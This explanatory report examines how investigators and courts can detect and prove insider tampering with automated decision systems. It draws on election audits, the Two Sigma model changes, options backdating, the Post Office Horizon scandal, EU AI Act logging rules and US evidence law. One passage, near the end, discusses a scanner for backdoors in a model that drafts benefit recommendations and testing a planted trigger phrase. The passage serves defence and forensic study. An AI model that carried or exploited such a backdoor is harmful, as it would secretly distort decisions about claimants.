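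A fresh decision by an official tests more of the process if the official works from the original documents instead of the agency's database and doesn't see the system's score. The agency should hand over its list of decisions before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise, an insider could correct the sampled claims and leave the rest.

The list that an investigator samples from must also be complete. If an insider removes 50 claims from it, nobody can sample them. Just as election officials count ballots without relying on the voting machines, the investigator could draw the sample from the bank's payment records instead. Any payment could then be selected, even if the agency's system contained no decision for it.

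The agency could also adapt Venezuela's tally sheets by having each of its 20 local offices send its daily number of claims, flags and cancelled flags to the national audit office and a claimants' organisation. If someone later deleted flags from the central database, the database's totals would no longer match the numbers the offices had sent. This works best if at least one recipient would gain from exposing a false total, as Venezuela's opposition did.

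A benefits agency can check the accuracy of its records more easily than an election office can, because it knows who made each claim and can contact the claimant, the employer and the landlord. Ballots have to stay anonymous, so election auditors can't ask voters whether the machine read their votes correctly.

### Where the comparison fails

A ballot nearly always has one correct reading. People disagree about faint or stray marks, but the hand count in Antrim changed only a few votes among about 16,000 ballots. Two honest caseworkers might disagree much more often about whether a couple live together or whether a claimant has looked hard enough for work.

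Suppose independent officials disagree with each other on 15% of claims, and tampering raises their disagreement with the system to 16%. An investigator would need more than 10,000 claims in each comparison to distinguish the two rates reliably. Separating facts from judgement is more practical. Officials can check incomes and dates against documents, and a computer can rerun the written rules. For the remaining judgements, an investigator can look for disagreements that all favour the same kind of claimant or involve the same caseworker.

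A risk-limiting audit is also designed to protect one overall result, whereas every benefits claim has its own result. Sixty-two ballots are enough in the example because at least 5% of the ballots would have to be wrong to change the winner. The insider at the benefits agency alters only 50 of 100,000 claims, and a random sample of 62 would have about a 3% chance of including any of them. Discovery sampling would need a much larger sample to find so few altered claims.

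Antrim's hand count covered only the presidential election, so it did not check one village's vote on whether to allow a marijuana shop. The first machine count of that vote was a tie, which would have defeated the proposal. When officials scanned the ballots again, the proposal passed by one vote, but the second count included three fewer ballots. Halderman found that one of the three appeared to contain a vote against the proposal. If that ballot was valid, the official result was wrong, but nobody asked for a recount before the deadline.

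An agency could give every claimant the right to a fresh decision, much as a losing candidate can request a recount. This would help someone an official had singled out for a false refusal, even if no random audit selected their claim. It would do nothing about the insider's 50 claims, because the people who benefit from them would never ask for a fresh decision.

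## What do financial investigations teach?

Investors who lose money usually want to know why, unlike an insider's accomplices. Financial firms also deal with banks, brokers and clients who keep their own records. Even so, an employee of the investment firm Two Sigma allegedly altered its prediction models for 21 months before anyone stopped him.

### Fourteen altered models

Two Sigma manages more than $150 billion, much of it with models that forecast stock prices. The firm stored the models' parameters, adjustable numbers that affect their forecasts, in a database. In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, issued an order against the firm. Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprints* summarises the SEC's account. From 2019, the firm knew that some employees had unrestricted access to the database, and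 staff warned senior management. The firm put off effective safeguards until the weakness had affected its investments. Between 2021 and 2023, one employee made dozens of unauthorised changes that affected 14 live models, all built by him or people who reported to him.

Two Sigma settled with the SEC without admitting or denying wrongdoing. It paid $90 million in penalties and, as Newsfile's *SEC Charges Two Sigma for Failing to Address Known Vulnerabilities* (2025) notes, had already repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. The SEC's order also criticised the firm for asking departing employees to declare that they had filed no complaint with a government agency, according to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*.

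The order settled only the case against the firm. In September 2025, the SEC sued Jian Wu, a former researcher and senior vice president at the firm. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu told the firm his models produced unique forecasts, when his secret changes made them largely replicate the forecasts of the firm's other models. He allegedly did this to increase his pay, which rose from $2.8 million for 2021 to $23 million for 2022.

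A forecast copied from another model can look excellent while adding no new information. Suppose a firm averages ten models with independent errors of equal size. If the tenth becomes a copy of the first, the first model's forecast counts for 20% of the average instead of 10%, and the variance of the average's error rises by a fifth. The firm then bets more heavily on one forecast than it intended. The SEC alleges that Wu's changes made Two Sigma trade in amounts and concentrations that departed from its strategies.

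Some clients lost about $165 million as a result, but Carlton Fields reports that others made more than $400 million in unintended gains. Anyone who looked only at the combined total would have seen a net gain.

Unexpected correlations between models revealed the changes. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of forecasts have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they rise and fall in exact proportion. Models that nobody has tampered with may still be somewhat correlated because they use similar data, so investigators need to compare the current correlation with the one at approval. If two models had a correlation of 0.2 then and have one of 0.8 now, an investigator can rerun both with their approved parameters on today's data. A result near 0.2 would show that the parameters had changed, while a result near 0.8 would point to a change in the market.

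The same check would miss the insider at the benefits agency. Suppose a swapped model moves 50 scores from three standard deviations above the average to one below and leaves the other 99,950 unchanged. The correlation between the approved model's scores and the installed model's would still be about 0.996. To detect the swap, the agency would have to compare the two models' scores claim by claim.

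Prosecutors have also charged Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* alleges that Wu tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release, which would make the approval records unreliable as well. It also alleges that he changed the parameters again after the firm had uncovered the scheme, to hide the earlier changes.

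Such late edits can destroy evidence or add to it, depending on the database. If a parameter goes from 0.2 to 0.9 and back, a database that keeps only current values shows just 0.2. One that keeps every version shows both edits, and the second is hard to explain as routine research. An investigator should therefore copy the database before the suspect learns of the inquiry. If the history is already gone, stored forecasts may help, because the investigator can test which parameter values reproduce them.

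Wu has denied responsibility for the losses. In a December 2023 court filing, quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), he blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and said that researchers commonly changed their models without approval. If that is true, the edit history alone can't show intent, since honest colleagues would have left similar entries. Prosecutors would need to rely more on the test data and the alleged attempt at a cover-up. The weak controls made the changes easier and gave the accused a defence.

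The firm fired Wu in 2024, and prosecutors described him as a fugitive when they announced the charges. No verdict or plea has become public since, so the claims against him remain allegations.

### The dates on stock options

Two Sigma could examine its own models. But outsiders used published dates and share prices to expose another hidden manipulation, the backdating of stock options, in some cases years after it happened.

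A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants the option. A lower fixed price makes the option worth more. Some companies looked back for a day when their shares had been cheap and recorded it as the grant date. If the price was $30 on the recorded date and $50 on the real one, an executive with 100,000 options was $2 million better off. This was legal if companies disclosed it and accounted for it properly, but many hid it from shareholders.

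In 1997, the economist David Yermack reported that share prices tended to rise after chief executives received options. He argued that companies timed the grants to come just before good news. In 2005, Erik Lie studied almost 6,000 grants made between 1992 and 2002. He found that prices also tended to fall before grants that followed no fixed schedule, so the recorded dates lay near low points. Part of the pattern came from movements of the whole stock market, which no executive could have foreseen, so Lie concluded that companies must have chosen at least some of the dates afterwards.

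A change in the law made it possible to test this. Before August 29, 2002, a company could report a grant weeks or months later, which left time to pick a date. After that, it had to report within two business days. Lie and Randall Heron found that the pattern then became much weaker. It disappeared for grants that companies reported within a day but persisted for those they reported late. If companies had simply timed grants well before favourable news, the pattern would not have depended so closely on when they reported them.

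Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many grants were false. Call a grant favourable if the shares did better in the month after it than in the month before. Suppose about half of honest grants are favourable by luck, and all backdated ones are. If a fraction m of grants are backdated, the favourable share is

p = m + (1 − m)/2, so m = 2p − 1.

If 60% of grants are favourable, about 20% are backdated. Using a more careful method, Heron and Lie estimated that companies had backdated or otherwise manipulated 23% of unscheduled market-price grants before the 2002 rule and 10% after it. They also estimated that about 29% of companies had manipulated at least one grant between 1996 and 2005.

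These estimates can't prove that a particular person's grant was backdated. In the example with 60 favourable grants out of 100, 20 are backdated and 40 are not, so an accusation based on one favourable grant would be wrong two times in three. A series of grants to the same person is much stronger evidence. A month has about 21 trading days, so the chance that six randomly dated grants all fall on the day with the lowest share price of their month is one in 21⁶, or about one in 86 million. Even among 10,000 executives, such a run would be very unlikely to occur by luck.

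In March 2006, the Wall Street Journal published calculations of this kind for named executives. More than 100 companies came under investigation, and many had to correct their accounts. William McGuire, the former head of the insurer UnitedHealth, agreed to a $468 million settlement. Gregory Reyes, who had run the technology company Brocade, was the first chief executive to face a criminal trial over backdating. A jury convicted him in 2007, an appeals court overturned the verdict because of a prosecutor's misstatement, and another jury convicted him in 2010. Investigators used the statistics to decide where to look, but they needed emails, board minutes and testimony to establish who had chosen the dates.

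The screen worked because the companies couldn't alter past share prices, and because anyone falsifying a date had an obvious reason to pick a day when the price was low. A benefits agency could look for a similar imbalance in its database edits. Suppose staff normally correct 400 income figures a month before scoring, half upwards and half downwards. If the insider lowers another 50, then 250 of the 450 edits, or 55.6%, are downward. The formula above gives m = 11.1%, which is the insider's share of all edits.

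One month of this imbalance is only weak evidence, at about 2.4 standard deviations from an even split. A year of it is about eight, a far clearer signal than the missing flags gave, because the investigator is looking at 5,400 edits instead of 1.2 million claims. Honest corrections may lean one way too, for instance because people forget to report a pay rise, so the agency would need to know the usual balance from earlier years. The insider could restore the balance by raising the recorded incomes of 50 strangers, but some of them might then be wrongly investigated or refused, and complain.

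### Controls that leave evidence

Accountants have long relied on separation of duties, which means that no one can carry out a sensitive transaction alone. The clerk who approves an invoice doesn't also send the payment or balance the books. Similarly, one person could propose a change to a model, a second approve it and a third install it, with the system refusing any change that lacks an approval. A researcher then couldn't alter a live parameter without help, and an investigator would have three people to question and three records to compare. The protection fails if all three people answer to the person who wants the change, as in Zhengzhou, where two officials had three others turn the depositors' codes red.

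Reconciliation compares two records of the same event, and it works best when the people who keep them have opposed interests. For example, a client's records might show that she owns 100 shares. If her broker's books show 90, she will complain, and if they show 110, the broker will want to correct them, so neither can quietly falsify the figure in their own favour.

Bernard Madoff's fraud shows what can happen without such a comparison. His firm claimed to trade for its clients and hold their assets. It also sent them statements listing trades it had invented, and the clients had only his word for what they owned. After the scheme collapsed in 2008, the SEC's inspector general found that the agency's staff had received detailed complaints for years but had never verified the trades with an independent third party.

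Both comparisons depend on old records surviving unchanged. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep some records for six years and many others, including business messages, for three. The rule long required brokers to keep electronic records in storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. In October 2022, the SEC added an alternative, a system that keeps a complete audit trail. The trail must record every change and deletion, when it was made and by whom, and must allow the firm to recreate the original record. A log of hashes alone would not allow this. However, the rule applies to brokers, and it may not cover a model's parameters.

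In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued separate guidance on models. It told banks to keep an inventory of their models and to document each one well enough for a newcomer to understand it. It also asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with enough independence and influence to get a model changed. People who neither built nor used the model were to check its design, monitor it in operation and compare its forecasts with what happened. If a validator chose the test data, it would be harder for a developer to pass with misleading data, as Wu allegedly did. But the guidance was mainly about honest errors and misuse, and a validator who examines a model once a year can miss a parameter that someone changes the day after the examination.

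### Who would notice at a public agency

Under the US government's internal control standards, federal agencies should have different people authorise, process, record and review transactions. An agency that does this for payments may still let one data scientist train, test and install its fraud model. Its auditors should ask whether a change to the model's cut-off score needs as many signatures as a payment of the same value.

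Reconciliation is harder to adapt. Comparing the agency's decisions with the bank's payments wouldn't reveal the insider's 50 claims, because the system approved them and the bank paid the approved amounts.

Wrongful refusals are even harder to notice because the money never leaves the agency. The accounts balance, and the budget may even look healthier. The claimant is the one with a reason to look for the error, but may assume the refusal was correct or be unable to afford a challenge. Unlike a bank customer, who can see a missing $500 on a statement, the claimant may have no figure to compare with the agency's.

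An agency can look for wrongful refusals without waiting for complaints. The US Department of Labor requires states to do this for unemployment insurance. Under its Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme, state investigators take random samples of paid and denied claims and recheck the facts, including with claimants and employers. Most states sample at least 480 payments and 450 denials a year.

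At the benefits agency, samples of that size would be much better at finding wrongful refusals than hidden favours. If the insider protects 50 of 100,000 claims a month, a yearly sample of 480 has only about a 21% chance of including any of them. If instead the agency refuses 2,000 claims a month and someone has rigged 50 of those refusals, a yearly sample of 450 refusals would include about 11 rigged ones, whether or not any claimants had complained.

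## Will the records still exist, and will a court accept them?

A claimant who suspects a rigged refusal may need a year to find a lawyer, and the insider's 50 hidden favours a month could go unnoticed for much longer. By then the agency may have legally deleted its logs.

### The EU's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name, and the deployer is whoever uses it. An agency that trains and uses its own fraud model is both provider and deployer.

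Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help to identify risks and any "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider hadn't planned when it first assessed the system. A secretly swapped model could well count. But the article specifies what the log must contain, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match, only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't require a log to include the hash of a fraud model or a caseworker's reason for cancelling a flag, or to be tamper-evident.

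*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from how staff delegate and supervise the work. Such a log could miss an insider who cancels flags by hand.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same minimum for providers. Other laws can change the period, and data protection law may require earlier deletion. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so a description of the approved model may still exist after every record of what it did has been deleted.

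The European Commission's *Article 73* covers serious incidents. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that these are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to outcomes such as death, serious harm to health, or breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report an incident, or 10 if someone died. It must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

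That rule should discourage a technician from restoring the approved model and destroying the only copy of the one that replaced it. However, the rule requires notice rather than permission, and it might not apply here because 50 fraudulent payments might not qualify as a serious incident.

### Which duties the EU postponed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main high-risk duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include the logging and retention duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26.

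Article 73 is in another chapter and kept its original date. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) likewise notes that the remaining provisions apply from August 2, 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are in the postponed part. Article 73 may therefore have little practical effect before December 2027.

A high-risk system already in service when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A fraud model installed in late 2026 could therefore run for more than three years before the Act required a log.

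The Act also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, such as Tipton's lottery code and New York's DNA software, because it doesn't count as AI. Yet most confirmed tampering involves ordinary software and databases.

### US rules and unfinished standards

In 2021, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to keep most security logs for 30 months, the first 12 in storage they could search quickly and the other 18 in slower storage. That is five times the EU minimum. These logs cover events such as logins and network connections, so they could help show who installed a file, but they need not contain the claim, the score or the model version.

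A separate April 2025 memo from the same office covers agencies' use of AI. If a system's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, the agency must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. The memo sets no retention period for decision logs. Federal records schedules set retention periods for case files, often several years, but a case file may hold only the final decision. Neither memo binds state agencies, and states run most US benefit systems.

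Technical standards could specify what a useful log contains. ISO and IEC have been drafting a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, and European standards bodies have been drafting another, prEN 18229-1, which also covers transparency and human oversight. Both were still drafts in 2025. When the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, it cited the late arrival of standards as one reason.

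### Deleted before anyone looked

Past cases give an idea of how long logs need to last. The table below shows what investigators would have lost if everyone had deleted logs after exactly six months, although the Act would not have applied to any of these cases.

| Case | Time until discovery or examination | Logs lost under a six-month limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin lottery | About 8 years from the first rigged draw to the analysis of the machine | All logs of the software update and the four rigged draws |
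| Iowa lottery | More than 10 months from the draw to the first suspicious phone call | Logs of the draw and of Tipton's visit the month before |
| New York DNA program | About 5 years from the change to outsiders seeing the code | All logs of the change |
| Two Sigma (alleged) | 21 months of changes | The first 15 months of edits |
| Houston transplant list (alleged) | About a year of entries in the indictment | Roughly the first six months of edits |
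| Zhengzhou health codes | Days | None |

These are only the cases that somebody discovered, so the usual delay is probably longer. Keeping records for 30 months would have preserved evidence of the edits at Two Sigma and the Houston entries in the indictment, but not the Wisconsin logs. Wisconsin's investigators had the machine itself, which no logging law would have required the state to keep.

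The benefits agency has the same problem. Even under favourable assumptions, the insider's missing flags take about a year to stand out statistically. By then the insider has cancelled 600 flags, and a six-month log covers only the last 300. US federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so an agency could delete most of the evidence while a prosecution was still possible.

Storage space rarely prevents an agency from keeping its logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes per event for their recorder. At that size, a log with one entry for each of 100,000 monthly claims would grow to about 6 gigabytes in ten years. Privacy is a better reason to delete records, since the full record of a claim includes income and household details. The agency could still keep every model version, setting and approval for much longer than claim records, because these usually contain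 little about individual claimants. An investigator could then rerun an old model on any claims that survived elsewhere, such as in an appeal file.

### The Post Office's computer evidence

British courts convicted hundreds of people on the strength of unreliable records. In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches and had to make good any shortfall that Horizon showed. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 of them for offences such as theft and false accounting, mostly in cases the Post Office brought itself.

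Software errors created some of the apparent shortfalls. In October 2015, Horizon recorded one £8,000 cash transfer to a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, four times, which made the branch appear £24,000 short. Nothing in the branch's accounts showed that three of the entries were false.

Fujitsu held more detailed transaction data and a log of known errors. The Post Office could request the transaction data, but its contract limited the number of requests, and it often prosecuted without them. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010. Her expert had data for only part of the period and could do little more than suggest possible faults. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

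Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office also denied that anyone could change a branch's transactions remotely, and repeated the denial publicly in 2015. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, described the staff's access in a civil case brought by 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters. In the older version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could appear under the sub-postmaster's own identity. Fujitsu used this access to repair faults, but a dishonest employee could have used it to frame someone, and the branch's records would have supported the accusation.

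The law made these records hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission advised that it was impractical. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. The Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all the evidence that defendants needed to challenge that presumption.

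In December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that the older version of Horizon had not been remotely robust and that bugs could cause shortfalls in both versions. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and to disclose evidence. In May 2024, Parliament took the unusual step of quashing most of the remaining convictions by statute.

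The presumption has been slower to change. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice invited evidence on whether to change it for criminal cases. It suggested treating software-generated evidence differently from records that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs. The consultation did not change the law, so the presumption applies until Parliament or the courts replace it. A fairer rule for tampered decision algorithms would make the agency disclose its error logs, its change history and a list of everyone with remote access before it could rely on the system's output.

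### From the server to the courtroom

A court needs to know that the file an expert examined is the one that was on the agency's server. Investigators establish this through a chain of custody, a record of everyone who held the evidence, when they held it, and what they did with it. If they find the insider's swapped model, they should copy the server's disk using a device that prevents changes to the original. They should then hash the copy, seal the original, and have each later holder sign for it.

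A matching hash shows that the copy hasn't changed since the seizure, but not what happened to the disk before that. In US courts, a gap in the chain of custody usually affects how much weight the evidence gets rather than whether the jury may hear it.

The US federal rules also require authentication, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party offering it claims. A party can authenticate a computer system's output by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result (Rule 901(b)(9)). Since December 2017, a qualified person can instead certify in writing that a system generated a record (Rule 902(13)) or that a copy matches the original, typically by comparing hashes (Rule 902(14)). The other side gets notice and can object. Statements that employees typed into a record may also have to satisfy the hearsay rules, for example by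 qualifying as entries made in the ordinary course of business.

The authentication requirement is easy to meet. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, notes that a certificate under Rule 902(13) does not establish that the information is reliable. Horizon's printouts could have been authenticated because they did come from Horizon. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 and discusses a proposal to abolish that rule because its wording confuses authentication with reliability.

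The committee is also preparing a rule on deepfakes, to hold in reserve. A party alleging that evidence was fabricated with generative AI would first have to produce some evidence of the fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. Unless the court ordered access to the original system, a claimant who suspected a fabricated log could be unable to produce that initial evidence, as Horizon's defendants were.

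### The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence

Rule 702 already requires an expert who relies on software to show that the method is reliable. The problem arises when nobody calls an expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) quotes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No federal rule squarely prevents such testimony.

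The proposed Rule 707 was meant to fill the gap. The first version, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except the output of basic scientific instruments. Many people who commented on it found the term too broad. In May 2026, the advisory committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence, to require advance notice and normally to require an expert. (One member of the committee is Valerie Caproni, the judge who ordered New York's crime laboratory to hand over its code.)

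The redraft has not become law. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June 2026 the committee above the drafters took no action for the time being and sent the rule back for further study. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, by the civil litigation advocacy group LCJ, notes that a symposium was scheduled for October to discuss whether the rule was necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

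### Could a scanner's alarm be evidence?

Suppose an expert wants to testify that Microsoft's scanner found a backdoor in the model that drafts benefit recommendations. Under Rule 702, the party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and applies a reliable method reliably. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*, judges have also considered whether the method has been tested and peer-reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use and whether the field accepts it.

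The scanner's published method and test results support admitting its findings, but its error rate is the main weakness. It was tested on only 13 clean models, so its false positive rate could be as high as about 21%. At that rate, an alarm would be only about four times as likely from a backdoored model as from a clean one. The main test also used models that gave one fixed reply, which a backdoored model writing benefit letters might not do. In its notes on the redraft, Furman's committee tells judges to ask whether anyone has validated a system in circumstances similar to the case before them. On this evidence, a judge would have good reason to exclude an alarm offered without other support.

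The trigger phrase is much easier to defend. The expert could run 200 stored claims through a preserved copy of the model, each with and without the phrase, and show how often the recommendation changes. The other side could repeat the experiment with its own claims. If the phrase changes the recommendations, the scanner's error rate on other models hardly matters. The jury would still need other evidence that someone had planted the phrase deliberately.

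A scan that finds nothing deserves the same scrutiny. If the agency's manager testified to that result but couldn't explain how the scanner worked, the testimony would fall into the gap in the evidence rules that Rule 707 was supposed to close.

In criminal trials, the Supreme Court's decision in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) limits experts' ability to pass on another analyst's findings when the defendant can't question that analyst. Furman reports that most lower courts now also bar experts from relying on such findings. The person who hashed the disk or ran the scan may therefore need to testify, perhaps years later.

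### When the agency refuses access

Sometimes the records exist but the organisation that holds them won't hand them over. Kenya's Supreme Court faced this after the presidential election of August 8, 2017. The electoral commission declared Uhuru Kenyatta the winner with 54% of the vote. His rival, Raila Odinga, alleged that someone had interfered with the computer system that transmitted the results.

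The constitution gave the court 14 days to decide. On August 28, the court ordered the commission to give both sides read-only access to material including the logs of who had entered its servers, under the supervision of court officials and independent experts. The commission provided some of the material but, citing security concerns, did not give full access to the servers and their logs.

The court annulled the election on September 1, by four votes to two. In its full judgment, it treated the refusal as a reason to accept Odinga's claims about the system. It concluded that either outsiders had broken in and interfered with the data, officials had interfered with it themselves, or the commission had bungled the transmission and couldn't verify its own results. The judges did not have to decide which of these had happened. They also relied on other failures, including that the commission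 declared the result before it had received all the forms from the polling stations.

The dissenting judges thought the evidence didn't justify overturning the voters' choice. One of them, Njoki Ndung'u, had examined the paper forms and found that they supported the declared result. Her objection is serious, because a commission might hide its logs out of incompetence even when the count is correct. But without an adverse inference (a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it), an organisation with something to hide would be better off withholding its records than producing them. Kenya held a new election in October, which Odinga boycotted and Kenyatta won.

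Under Rule 37(e) of the US federal civil procedure rules, if a party should have preserved electronic records for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so and can't replace them, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion after six months, before anyone expected a lawsuit, would not normally justify that instruction. A claimant who suspects tampering should therefore write to the agency early and ask it to preserve the logs, the model file and her original claim.

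If the agency defied an order to produce those records, a court could appoint a neutral expert to inspect the system in private, bar the agency from relying on the system's score, or overturn the agency's decision and order someone who hasn't seen the score to decide the case again. The court could do any of these without knowing who had tampered with the system, or whether anyone had. Prosecutors would still have to prove the insider's guilt, because an agency's failure to hand over its logs is not evidence against an individual employee.
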